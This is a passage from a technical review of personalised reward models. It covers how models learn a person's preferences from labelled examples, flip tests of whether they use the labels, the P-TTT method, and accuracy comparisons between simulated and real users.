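Russin and colleagues found the patterns expected from both a scale and chaining, often in the same model. Their transformers had learned to write out intermediate steps before answering. When the order was stored in the weights, accuracy rose with the distance between the items, as a scale predicts, but when the prompt gave a new order, accuracy fell with distance, as chaining predicts. Forty human participants showed the same reversal. So did 15 of 18 language models when they compared familiar things, such as the populations of countries, and then the invented heights of named people.

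Interventions on the small transformers and on Qwen3-32B, an open language model, support the idea that these models use two separate mechanisms. Erasing the direction that encoded rank reduced accuracy on familiar orders but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling the attention heads that read the relevant facts in the prompt had the opposite effect.

The mechanism a network acquires depends on how varied its training is. When Russin and colleagues trained networks mostly on one order, the networks memorised it and did poorly on new orders in the prompt. With 100 equally common orders, they did well on new orders but memorised less. Between these extremes, the same network could both memorise orders and do well on new ones. Preference models trained on a population that mostly agrees also risk memorising the common ranking and doing poorly on new ones.

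The usual training procedure for preference models offers some protection against copying, because many of the target pairs do not appear in the context. The third row of the table describes a similar case, in which copying was not enough for Geerts and colleagues' models.

All of these experiments used labels without noise. Real choices are noisy, which allows a stricter test, because a Bradley–Terry scale predicts how likely someone is to pick each item as well as which one they prefer. If someone picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.73 each, the odds multiply, so they should pick A over C with probability 0.88. A model that had learned only the order could predict any probability above 0.5.

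### What happens with cyclic choices

Copying past choices works better than fitting a reward scale when the choices are cyclic. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each item has one win and one loss, so the best-fitting scale gives all three the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair, while a lookup table of the past choices predicts all three correctly.

A single cycle can also distort the rest of a ranking. Cheng and Lippl studied nine items, A to I, in which each beats the next but F also beats D. A model that only places items on a scale gives D, E and F the same rank and orders the others correctly. A model that also memorises pairs can learn the exception, but it tends to rank F above D, which lowers the items before the cycle and raises those after it. Without a penalty on the weights and with α = 0.15, C's lead over G shrinks from 0.70 to 0.30. Above α = 1/3, the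 model wrongly ranks G above C.

Cheng and Lippl found similar errors when they fine-tuned small language models on the results of sports matches and poker hands. The models usually ordered unseen pairs correctly when both items were on the same side of the cycle, but some did worse than chance when the items were on opposite sides.

A model can also represent a cycle without memorising each pair, by placing items in a plane instead of on a line. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) scores a pair of items with vectors v and w as (Rv)ᵀw, where R rotates v by 90 degrees. For unit vectors, this score is the sine of the angle from v to w, so three items spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next by 0.87. On four artificial datasets of cyclic preferences, reward models that computed such vectors from the text of the answers were right 100% of the time, compared with 50–63% for Bradley–Terry models.

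Language models may already represent some familiar cycles this way, but the evidence is weak. Singh found that in a small open model, the months fitted a line less well (correlation 0.41) than the digits did (0.81), and took this as a sign that the months form a loop. A poor fit to a line could have other causes, and Singh did not test for a loop directly.

In all these experiments, the models stored the cycles in their weights. The copying transformer that Geerts and colleagues trained should be able to reproduce a cycle from its prompt, because it only has to find the matching pair, but they did not test this.

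## Do language models use the labels in the examples, or only the text?

Some language models trained on context pairs follow the labels closely, while others make little use of them. The one-layer rule always uses the labels. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in every context pair changes the sign of each label zₗ, so the preference moment μ becomes −μ and a predicted probability of p becomes 1 − p. For the four choices used to illustrate the rule, the swap changes the prediction with the identity matrix from 0.56 to 0.44. Sun and colleagues guarantee this dependence on the labels by using only the labels as attention values. A language model receives the labels as a few words alongside hundreds of words of questions and answers, and has to learn to use them.

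Researchers can check whether a model uses the labels with a flip test, in which they swap labels, leave the rest of the text alone and see whether the predicted choice changes. Even an ideal model will sometimes predict the same choice after a swap. Suppose 95% of the training population pick the long answer with probability 0.8 and the other 5% pick it with probability 0.2. After the choices long, long, long, short, the ideal model gives "long" a probability of 0.80. With every label swapped, it still gives "long" 0.53, because people who prefer short answers are so rare. A fair flip test therefore needs swaps that would change an ideal model's predicted choice.

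### A flip test on small reward models

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on reward models built from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained the models on three datasets of simulated users, with four context pairs in each prompt. In UF-P-2, one user always prefers the answer with the higher existing rating for helpfulness, and the other prefers the one with the higher rating for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a user who cares about following instructions and one who cares about truthfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted mix of ten existing reward models.

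The researchers kept an altered context only if at least one of their simulated users would have made those choices, and if every such user would pick the other answer in the query pair. They therefore did not always swap all four labels. In UF-P-2, which has only two users, a valid swap turns one user's choices into the other's.

They then took the query pairs that a model had predicted correctly and measured how often the prediction changed after a valid swap. An ideal model would change its prediction every time. The trained models changed theirs 14% of the time, averaged over the datasets and both models.

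Telling the model to read the labels did not reliably help. In both training and testing, Wang and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the labels, not the order of the answers, showed what the user liked. For the Qwen model, the flip rate rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

### What the models may have learned instead

The models did use the context pairs. On UF-P-2, adding them raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% for the Qwen model and from 50% to almost 100% for the Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the text, such as which questions the user had asked before.

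A model could plausibly predict preferences from the text alone, but only by memorising the training samples. The four context pairs in each sample were drawn at random from a shared pool of 100, so which questions appear in a prompt is unrelated to the user's tastes. But there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four pairs from 100, so the questions identify the training sample almost uniquely.

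A model could use the text of the examples to memorise the training answers, without using the labels. Suppose a query pair appears twice in the training data, once for each user, and the users prefer different answers. Such pairs seem to be common in UF-P-2, because training accuracy is low without context, when a model could otherwise memorise the answer to each query pair. With context, the two samples usually look different even without the labels, since two random draws of four pairs from the pool have no pair in common 85% of the time. The model can then memorise that the first answer is preferred when the context contains a question about, say, tax law, and that the second is preferred when it contains a question about gardening.

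Memorised combinations don't help with new query pairs, which would explain why the Qwen model predicted only 53% of the test pairs in UF-P-2 correctly after reaching 97% in training. The high training accuracy therefore shows that the model used the context to recognise training samples, but it is little evidence of whether the model can use the context to learn about a person.

The flip test helps explain the low test accuracy. A model can perform at chance because it doesn't use the labels, or because it uses them but often in the wrong direction. In the second case, swapping the labels would change many predictions, so the low flip rate suggests that the model doesn't use them.

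A simple check would be to delete the labels from the training contexts and measure training accuracy again. If accuracy stayed near 97%, the models could not have needed the labels to reach it.

### Models that follow reversed labels

Hong and colleagues got a very different result with ICRM, whose loss adds a confidence score and a penalty on overconfidence to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They trained models with three and four billion parameters. In one test, they drew context pairs and query pairs from SafeRLHF, where the standard label favours the safer answer. They then reversed all the labels, so that the model had to prefer the more harmful answer:

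| Context pairs | Accuracy, standard labels | Accuracy, reversed labels | Minimum flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 55% | 34% |
| 2 | 83% | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| 8 | 89% | 87% | 85% |
| 32 | 89% | 88% | 87% |

Hong and colleagues report a best result of 89% with reversed labels. The last column is calculated from the other two so that the results can be compared with Wang and colleagues' test. With four context pairs, the model is right on 88% of the query pairs under standard labels and 86% under reversed labels. It is therefore right under both on at least 74% of the pairs, so at least 84% of the predictions that were correct under standard labels flip when the labels are reversed. Wang and colleagues' models, also with four context pairs, flipped 14%.

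The three static reward models were right on only 10–13% of the reversed pairs. This follows from their accuracy on the standard labels, because they saw no context and could not change their answers. ICRM needed more examples on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where its accuracy on reversed labels was 75% with four context pairs and 86% with 32.

ICRM also responds to mixtures of standard and reversed labels. In the revised version of their paper, Hong and colleagues took context pairs from SafeRLHF and used moral dilemmas as query pairs. The calibration error, which compares the share of reversed labels with the share of predictions that follow them, fell from 0.099 with 8 context pairs to 0.076 with 64. A model that ignored the labels and always gave the standard answer would have an error of about 0.5. Since the dilemmas differ in kind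 from the context pairs, the model can't have done this just by finding a similar question and copying its label.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence about whether models use the labels. They filled the context with a mix of pairs in which the assistant should answer a harmless request and pairs in which it should refuse a harmful one, and varied the proportions. Depending on the mix, the three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on requests it should answer ranged from about 20% to 100%. But the requests also differ between the two kinds of pairs, so a model could respond to the share of harmful requests in the context without using the labels.

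### Whether models need training to use the labels

Adding examples to a static reward model's prompt does not make it adaptive. Hong and colleagues gave two released static models the same examples as ICRM on RM-Bench, which tests chat, safety, code and mathematics. Between no examples and 64, one model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8% and the other's from 68.2% to 64.9%. ICRM rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, so it needed many examples to match the better static model with none. The test shows that models must be trained to benefit from examples, but it does not show which part of the examples helps, because all the labels were standard.

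Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, designed a test in which either answer to a question could be preferred, depending on the user, so a model can't succeed by always picking the answer most people would like. Language models without special training struggled to infer preferences from past feedback, both when they scored answers and when they wrote them. Fine-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters did better, and Jin, Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was almost necessary.

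Untrained models make some use of labels, at least on easier tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave models film reviews labelled positive or negative, then swapped the labels in the examples. With eight correctly labelled examples, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model classified about 93% of new reviews correctly. With eight swapped examples, 52–53% of its answers followed the swapped labels, so about half of its correct answers flipped, a far higher rate than in Wang and colleagues' trained models.

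Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot reverse the meaning of a label, mainly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it is always zero when there are only two labels. The other figures show that the model's answers partly followed the examples and partly followed the ordinary meaning of the words. "Chosen" and "rejected" have ordinary meanings too, and a pretrained model probably associates "chosen" with polite, safe and accurate answers.

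### Why the studies disagree

The two main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Wang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 and 1 billion | 3 and 4 billion |
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained only |
| Training data | Simulated users who disagree | Four datasets, each assumed to follow one standard |
| Context pairs in training | 4, from a pool of 100 | 1 to 16, from the training data |
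| Training loss | Log loss | Expected log loss plus a KL penalty |
| Labels swapped in the test | Those that make another user fit | All, or a chosen share |

Model size is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a language model examples from a user worked better than steering it with a reward model, but only in models with at least three billion parameters. At seven billion, the advantage was about three points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated text shares with a reference text. This shows that larger models gain more from examples, but it doesn't show that the gain comes from the labels.

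But size cannot be the whole explanation. In the comparison of training losses described earlier, Hong and colleagues used the same model size and data for each loss. With 16 or more context pairs, the model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss tracked the share of flipped labels much less closely than ICRM did, which suggests that the loss matters a lot. Wang and colleagues trained their in-context models with the ordinary loss.

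Repeating training samples could matter just as much. Hong and colleagues passed over their data only once, in 512 updates of 128 comparisons each, so memorising the answer to a comparison could not help on a later update. Wang and colleagues' models must have seen their training samples more than once, since they reached 97% on them but only 53% on new ones.

The labels also conveyed different things in the two datasets. Each SafeRLHF pair compares a safer answer with a more harmful one, and after a full reversal all the context pairs favor the same kind of answer. In UF-P-2, the model has to distinguish someone who values helpfulness from someone who values honesty, and many good answers have both qualities. That makes the task harder, but not impossible for small models. With Wang and colleagues' repair, described below, the same half-billion-parameter model reached 75% accuracy on UF-P-2.

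It is unclear why ICRM uses the labels in its context. Hong and colleagues do not describe reversing any labels in training, so a model could have learned each dataset's standard and ignored the labels. Their starting models may already have had some tendency to follow the examples, as Krishna Kumar's results suggest for the larger Llama model, and training with the KL penalty may have preserved or strengthened that tendency. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

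*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found even less sensitivity to the user than Wang and colleagues did. The researchers had several personalised reward models each pick the best of 64 candidate texts for a user, then gave each model another user's context or fitted parameters, so both the text and the labels changed. The average ROUGE-L score, which also measures overlap with a reference text and runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0008. But if the 64 candidates were very similar, choosing a different one would hardly have changed the score. A flip test on individual comparisons avoids this problem, so it is more informative.

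The most useful experiment would remove the shortcut from Wang and colleagues' training data. Whenever two users disagree on a query pair, their prompts would contain the same four context pairs in the same order and differ only in the users' labels for those pairs. A model that ignored the labels would make the same prediction for both users and be right for exactly one of them, however much it memorised.

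Researchers could then train eight models, one for each combination of size (half a billion or four billion parameters), data (original or matched) and loss (ordinary or with a KL penalty), and run the same flip test on each. If matching the contexts raised the flip rate of the small models with the ordinary loss, the cause would be the way the contexts were drawn. If only the larger models improved, size would be the better explanation, and if only the models with the KL penalty improved, the loss would be. The test should use new query pairs, because a model could still memorise the labels together with the text.

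### Building the labels into the weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), forces the model to use the labels. It is the version described earlier that stores the context in temporary weights. For each context pair, P-TTT adds ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, with the same step size η and vector v for every pair. The model reads the chosen and rejected answers separately, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the vectors that enter this matrix at the last position of each answer. When the model later scores a new answer, the changed matrix multiplies that answer's k.

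The update is a gradient step on the loss vᵀWk⁻ − vᵀWk⁺ with respect to the matrix W. The step makes the output for the chosen answer, Wk⁺, point more in the direction v and the output for the rejected answer, Wk⁻, point less in that direction. The model computes v from v_r, the weights of its final reward layer, so v is related to high reward. Because the loss is linear in W, its gradient is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ for any W, and the model can apply this formula without backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients.

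The result is the one-layer vote again. Let dₗ be the second answer's k minus the first's in context pair l, and define d_q in the same way for the query pair. If the person chose the second answer, k⁺ − k⁻ equals dₗ, and if they chose the first, it equals −dₗ. In both cases it is zₗdₗ. When the reward layer reads the output of the changed matrix directly, the context pairs change the reward gap on the query pair by

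Δ = η(v_rᵀv) Σ zₗ dₗᵀd_q.

This is linear attention, with the past answers as keys and the new answer as the query. The values are +v for chosen answers and −v for rejected ones. Unlike in the rule of Sun and colleagues, the attention matrix U is a multiple of the identity, so training cannot adjust the similarity score through U. Training adjusts the features instead, because k depends on all the earlier layers. P-TTT also adds up the votes instead of averaging them, so repeating the same four choices doubles Δ but leaves the one-layer rule's prediction unchanged.

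Wang and colleagues prove in their first theorem that swapping every label changes the sign of every zₗ and turns the adjustment Δ into −Δ. The model adds this adjustment to g, the reward gap it would predict for everyone, so swapping the labels changes the full gap from g + Δ to g − Δ. The prediction flips only if Δ is larger than g in absolute value.

In the example with four choices, the votes add up to 1. If η(v_rᵀv) is 0.25 and g is zero, the probability is 0.56 before the swap and 0.44 after it, as in the one-layer rule. If g is 0.3, the probability falls from 0.63 to 0.51, so the model still predicts the same answer. Sun and colleagues fix the relevant weights at zero, so their rule has no g. For real users, g is useful because most people share some preferences, but it can also keep weak evidence about an unusual person from changing the prediction.

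The theorem also assumes a single transformer block. In the trained models, every sixth layer has a matrix that changes with the context, and the layers above transform its output nonlinearly, so the adjustment may not reverse exactly.

P-TTT had an average flip rate of 78%, compared with 14% for the models that read the context pairs in their prompt. Part of P-TTT's remaining 22% may come from the shared preferences in g, and part from contexts in which Wang and colleagues swapped only some of the labels, because each swap changes Δ by just twice that pair's vote.

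The flip rate partly overlaps with the method's higher accuracy as evidence. If a model gives both users in UF-P-2 the same answer to a query pair on which they disagree, it is right for only one of them. To be right 75% of the time on such pairs, it must answer correctly for both users on at least half of them. At least two thirds of its correct predictions on these pairs must therefore flip when one user's labels replace the other's.

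Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues help separate the effect of the labels from that of the text. In the first, they stored the context in the same weights but replaced the preference loss with one based on predicting the next word. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75% to 50%, so storing the context in the weights was not enough by itself. In the second, they added the context pairs to the full version's prompt while it scored new answers. Accuracy rose by less than half a point, so the text of the examples added almost nothing once the labels had shaped the weights.

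## How accurately do trained models predict the choices of new people?

In the broadest recent comparison, from October 2026, the best personalised reward model was about three to six percentage points more accurate than a static reward model at predicting the choices of new, real people. Gains of 20 points or more mostly come from tests on simulated users. Researchers can give each simulated user consistent tastes and can make different users' tastes conflict.

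Accuracy here means the share of query pairs in which the model favours the answer the person chose. Guessing gives 50%, but a static model can do much better if people agree. If nine people in ten prefer the same answer in every pair, a static model that always predicts the majority's choice is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual. The most useful figure is therefore the gain over a static model on the same pairs.

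### Survey answers of groups and individuals

In the 2023 tests of GPO, Zhao and colleagues gave the model 15 or 20 of a new group's survey answers. The surveys had 500 multiple-choice questions for the 22 US demographic groups and 2,554 for the 14 countries. The score measured how closely the predicted share of a group choosing each option matched the real share. GPO scored 7.1% higher than the best alternative on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. The best alternative on the US groups was a language model fine-tuned to use the same examples in its prompt. Language models without that fine-tuning did worse with the examples than without them.

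The comparison lacks an important baseline, the average answer of the training groups. All the groups answered the same questions, so GPO could learn during training how people in general answer each one. It learned more than that in at least some cases, such as a question about climate change where its predictions shifted towards the real answers of particular groups.

The GPO paper also tests the method on individuals, using 100 people from each of 15 surveys and 30 answers per person. For each survey, the model trained on 40 people and predicted the answers of the other 60, using 12 of each person's answers as context. GPO predicted people's choices more accurately than the other methods did. The 60 were real people who were not in the training data, but each question offered a few fixed options, which are probably easier for a model to tell apart than two long chatbot answers.

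### Simulated users who disagree

The September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues is harder, because the simulated users disagree so much that a static model can do little better than guess. Every method that uses a person's choices received four context pairs. The table shows accuracy with the half-billion-parameter model:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
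| Context pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| Meta reward modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Meta reward modeling (MRM) gives each person their own mix of a few shared reward functions. Training finds a starting mix that adapts to each person in a few gradient steps on their context pairs. P-TTT instead stores the labels in temporary weights.

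The static model scores 49.9% on UF-P-2 because it makes the same prediction for both users, who disagree about nearly every pair. It probably scores above 50% on UF-P-4 because that benchmark has four users, and when three of them agree and one doesn't, predicting the majority's choice is correct 75% of the time.

The UF-P-2 test has 832 samples, so a model that guessed would score within about 3.4 points of 50% 95% of the time. The 53.3% for context pairs in the prompt is barely distinguishable from guessing, while the results for MRM and P-TTT are far outside that range. With the one-billion-parameter model, the top of the ranking was the same, and P-TTT scored 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. Context pairs in the prompt reached 56.0% on PersonalLLM with that model, but the result varied widely between training runs.

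Most of these results don't measure accuracy on new people. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 use the same two or four users in training and testing, and only the questions are new. PersonalLLM has 100 users in training and adds 20 new ones for the test, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for both groups combined. P-TTT's accuracy on the new users could therefore be lower than the reported 61.3%.

GPO's poor showing has several possible causes, which the experiment does not separate:

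- Each survey example gave the share of a whole group that chose an option, whereas a context pair gives one binary label, and there were only four of them.
- Answers to survey questions on related subjects tend to go together. To tell the users of UF-P-2 apart, a model has to judge whether a long answer is more helpful or more honest.
- The single vector that GPO receives for each answer may not record the difference between helpfulness and honesty, especially if it comes from a small language model.
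- The survey score gives partial credit. If a group splits 60–40 on a question, predicting an even split is off by only ten points, but on a preference pair the model is either right or wrong.

### Examples of a standard instead of a person

ICRM's main accuracy test involves no individual people. Hong and colleagues drew context pairs from one of the four domains of RM-Bench and query pairs from the same domain, all with standard labels. The static Bradley–Terry model saw no examples:

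| Domain | ICRM, 1 example | ICRM, 64 examples | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 48.2% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Safety | 85.6% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Code | 50.2% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| Mathematics | 58.0% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Average | 60.5% | 70.8% | 70.2% |

With 64 examples, ICRM's average is 0.6 points above the static model's, which is less than the variation between ICRM's runs. About half of its improvement comes from chat, where it starts at chance. The examples therefore contributed more to adaptability, such as the ability to follow reversed safety labels, than to accuracy.

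This tradeoff is reasonable for a developer whose standards change often. It makes less sense for predicting one person's choices, because few people will compare 64 pairs of answers before an assistant becomes useful to them.

### Real people

The October 2026 comparison comes from Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*. They tested several personalised reward models on two datasets with simulated users and two with real ones. In Reddit TLDR, people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in Chatbot Arena they compared chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. The table gives the accuracy for new users only:

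| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | HelpSteer2 (simulated) | Reddit TLDR (real) | Chatbot Arena (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static reward model | 89.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| GPO | 89.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| MRM | 92.0% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| LoRe | 94.0% | 70.1% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

GPO is the only method in the table that learns about a person purely from examples in its input, and for real people it did no better than the static model. MRM beat the static model by more than five points on the Reddit summaries but scored slightly below it on Chatbot Arena, where each new person supplied 12 labelled pairs. PerSPL scored highest on every dataset, though its 2.9-point lead over the static model on Chatbot Arena is about as large as the variation between runs.

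The PersonalLLM column shows why accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. GPO scores 89.6% here but 50.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests, although the datasets have the same name. The static model scores 89.0% here, so most of these simulated users must agree about most pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues' users split almost evenly. GPO beats the static model by 0.6 points here and by 1.4 points in Wang and colleagues' tests.

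LoRe and PerSPL compute reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. Each person's weights are a mix of a few shared reward vectors, so fitting a new person takes only a handful of new numbers. PerSPL also learns from unlabelled answers. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so a model might give one question's answers rewards of 101 and 100 and another's 1 and 0. The rejected answer to the first question then scores far above the chosen answer to the second, so a single reward is a poor guide to whether the person would like an answer.

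PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average reward of each pair towards zero. Shifting both pairs in the example to 0.5 and −0.5 keeps the right order within each pair and makes the rewards comparable between questions. For each person, the method then estimates how likely an answer is to have been chosen, given its reward. It labels the unlabelled answers whose labels it can predict with the most confidence, then trains again on these and the original pairs. The same answer can get different labels for different people. Xu and colleagues gave only PerSPL this extra data, so its lead does not show that it makes better use of a person's own choices.

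Real people seem to be hard to predict for reasons other than being new. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL's accuracy was two points lower for new people than for those in its training data, who had supplied about twice as many labelled pairs. The accuracy of the static model, which doesn't adapt to anyone, also fell by two points. The larger problem is probably that individual tastes explain only some of the disagreement between real people. The rest may be noise, which would limit the accuracy of even a perfect model. For example, if people who saw the same pair twice made the same choice 85% of the time, a model with their exact choice probabilities would be about 92% accurate. Asking some participants the same questions twice would show how far current models are from that limit.

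Results on PRISM, a collection of real people's judgements of chatbot answers, conflict. Rezk and colleagues trained seven kinds of personalised reward model on 1,232 people and tested them on 139 others, who had each supplied about 15 comparisons. A static model, which was not personalised, was right on 64.5% of all test pairs, the best personalised model on 62.7%, and the worst on 49.1%. These models had half a billion parameters, and most fitted numbers for each person instead of reading examples.

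Singh and colleagues report that FSPO, which does read examples, predicted 82.8% of held-out PRISM choices, against 61.7% for a model trained without them. The two static results are similar, so the test pairs may have been about equally hard. If so, this is the strongest evidence that in-context prediction works for real people. However, Singh and colleagues don't report how many examples they used or how they split each person's choices. PRISM participants compared several answers to the same question. If pairs from one conversation ended up in both the context and the query, the model could succeed by recognising an answer that the person had already chosen. Running FSPO on Rezk and colleagues' split, which uses different conversations for the context and the query, would show whether its accuracy depends on this overlap.

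### From predicted choices to written answers

FSPO's best-known results are win rates, which measure how good the model's own answers are. A judge sees one answer from FSPO and one from another model and picks the better one for a given user. A model can win this comparison by writing better answers for everyone, so a win rate of 70% does not mean the model predicts 70% of a person's choices.

Singh and colleagues used FSPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on more than a million synthetic preferences in three tasks: reviewing films and books, explaining things to people with different levels of education, and answering everyday questions for 1,500 invented people. The trained model won 87% of comparisons with the original model on average, as judged by a language model given a description of each simulated user. In a study of 50 real people, each person labelled nine pairs of answers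 and then compared answers to 11 new questions. The FSPO model won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data without personalisation.

Part of this success has little to do with personalisation. On the everyday-question task, which the human study also used, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons for simulated users. A model trained on the same preferences without seeing any of the user's choices won 72.4%. The human study did not include that model, so we can't tell how much of the 68% came from adapting to the person.

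For simulated users, FSPO did even better when it first wrote a description of the user. Its win rate was then 90.3%, close to the 90.9% for a model that received the true description. The judge also used the true description, and the same procedure had labelled the training data, so the test partly measures how well FSPO learned to match the judge's choices for each user.

The drop from 82.6% with simulated users to 68% with real users is the clearest sign of a gap between the two groups, though the tests also differ in other ways. In the human study, Singh and colleagues matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints. Real people may also choose less consistently than a language model simulating a user from a written description.

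*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives another reason to distrust simulated judges. Its reward models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict people's ratings of personalised answers. Their scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The stronger language-model judges, including GPT-5.4, did about as well. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another and were rating answers meant for someone else, so 0.3 may understate how well a model could predict the user's own rating.

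Also, a model that predicts choices well does not necessarily write well. To compare the two abilities, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. Each preference pair contains the author's own title and the title of a similar paper. Models also had to write a title from the abstract, and the team used ROUGE-1 to compare it with the author's.

To turn a reward model's predictions into text, they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model considers its most likely next words and picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward. The alternative was to put eight of the author's past preference pairs in the prompt, either at random or chosen for their similarity to the new abstract:

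| Language model | No examples | Static reward | Personalised reward (LoRe) | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

The static reward model ranked 85% of the title pairs correctly and the personalised one 66%, yet the titles generated with their guidance were equally close to the real ones. Across all the methods, ranking accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the real titles. In models with at least three billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt without a reward model beat every reward-guided method.

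Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a personalised reward model. The result is strong for reward-guided decoding, but it may not extend to other uses. The scores in the two reward columns are so similar that the rewards may hardly have affected which words the model chose, whereas a reward model has more influence when it picks the best of several complete answers.

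The benchmark also measures personal taste only loosely. A static model could rank 85% of the pairs correctly without knowing the author, presumably because the topic often reveals which title is right. Examples may have improved the writing by showing what titles in the author's field look like rather than what the author prefers. Giving the model examples from another author in the same field would distinguish between these explanations.

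The study shows that win rates can be meaningless when a reward model scores text it guided, which is a common practice. The static reward model scored its guided text above the unguided text 99.9% of the time, although the ROUGE-1 scores were nearly the same.

### What makes the predictions more accurate

More examples help, but the first few may not be enough to beat a good model without personalisation. On everyday questions for simulated users, FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one example of the user's choices to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. Its unpersonalised counterpart, which saw no examples, won 72.4%, so FSPO was clearly better only with eight examples.

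The choice of examples matters most when there are few of them. When ICRM was given one example, its accuracy on chat had a standard deviation of 12.6 points between runs that drew different examples. With 64 examples, the standard deviation was 3.0 points. In Pref-LaMP, choosing similar examples instead of random ones added 1.5 points for the largest model, almost as much as random examples added over none. An assistant with a long record of someone's choices should therefore search it for comparisons like the new one, instead of using the most recent ones.

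The people in the training data have to differ in many ways, but each person has to choose consistently. Singh and colleagues found that one language model's answers to the same question were nearly identical in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 is the same meaning. They lowered the average to 0.71 by having several models write from different viewpoints.

Their descriptions of simulated users also left many choices open, so the labels were inconsistent. For each open choice, they picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description. This cut the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. They also regenerated the data if users disagreed too much, because the model can apply what it learns from one user to another only if the two users' tastes overlap.

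Simulated users who almost never contradict themselves make training easier, but they may be unlike real people, and a model trained on them will treat each real choice as stronger evidence than it is. Simulated users may also be too alike. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for people in randomised trials, mentions as background that simulated responses vary less than human ones. A preference model trained on users who are too alike would have too narrow a prior and would adapt too little to unusual people. Adding even a modest number of real users' choices could correct both problems, but none of these studies measures how many are needed.

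Model size also matters, as the titles in Pref-LaMP show, but nobody has isolated its effect on predicting choices. The models that researchers have trained to use a person's past choices have at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

Training may still matter more than size. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a fine-tuned language model called Chiron predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models. This is a relative gain, equivalent to an increase from 50% to 64% accuracy. It is also the best case, so the typical gain is smaller. The study covers human behaviour in general, and choices between two written answers may be harder or easier to predict.
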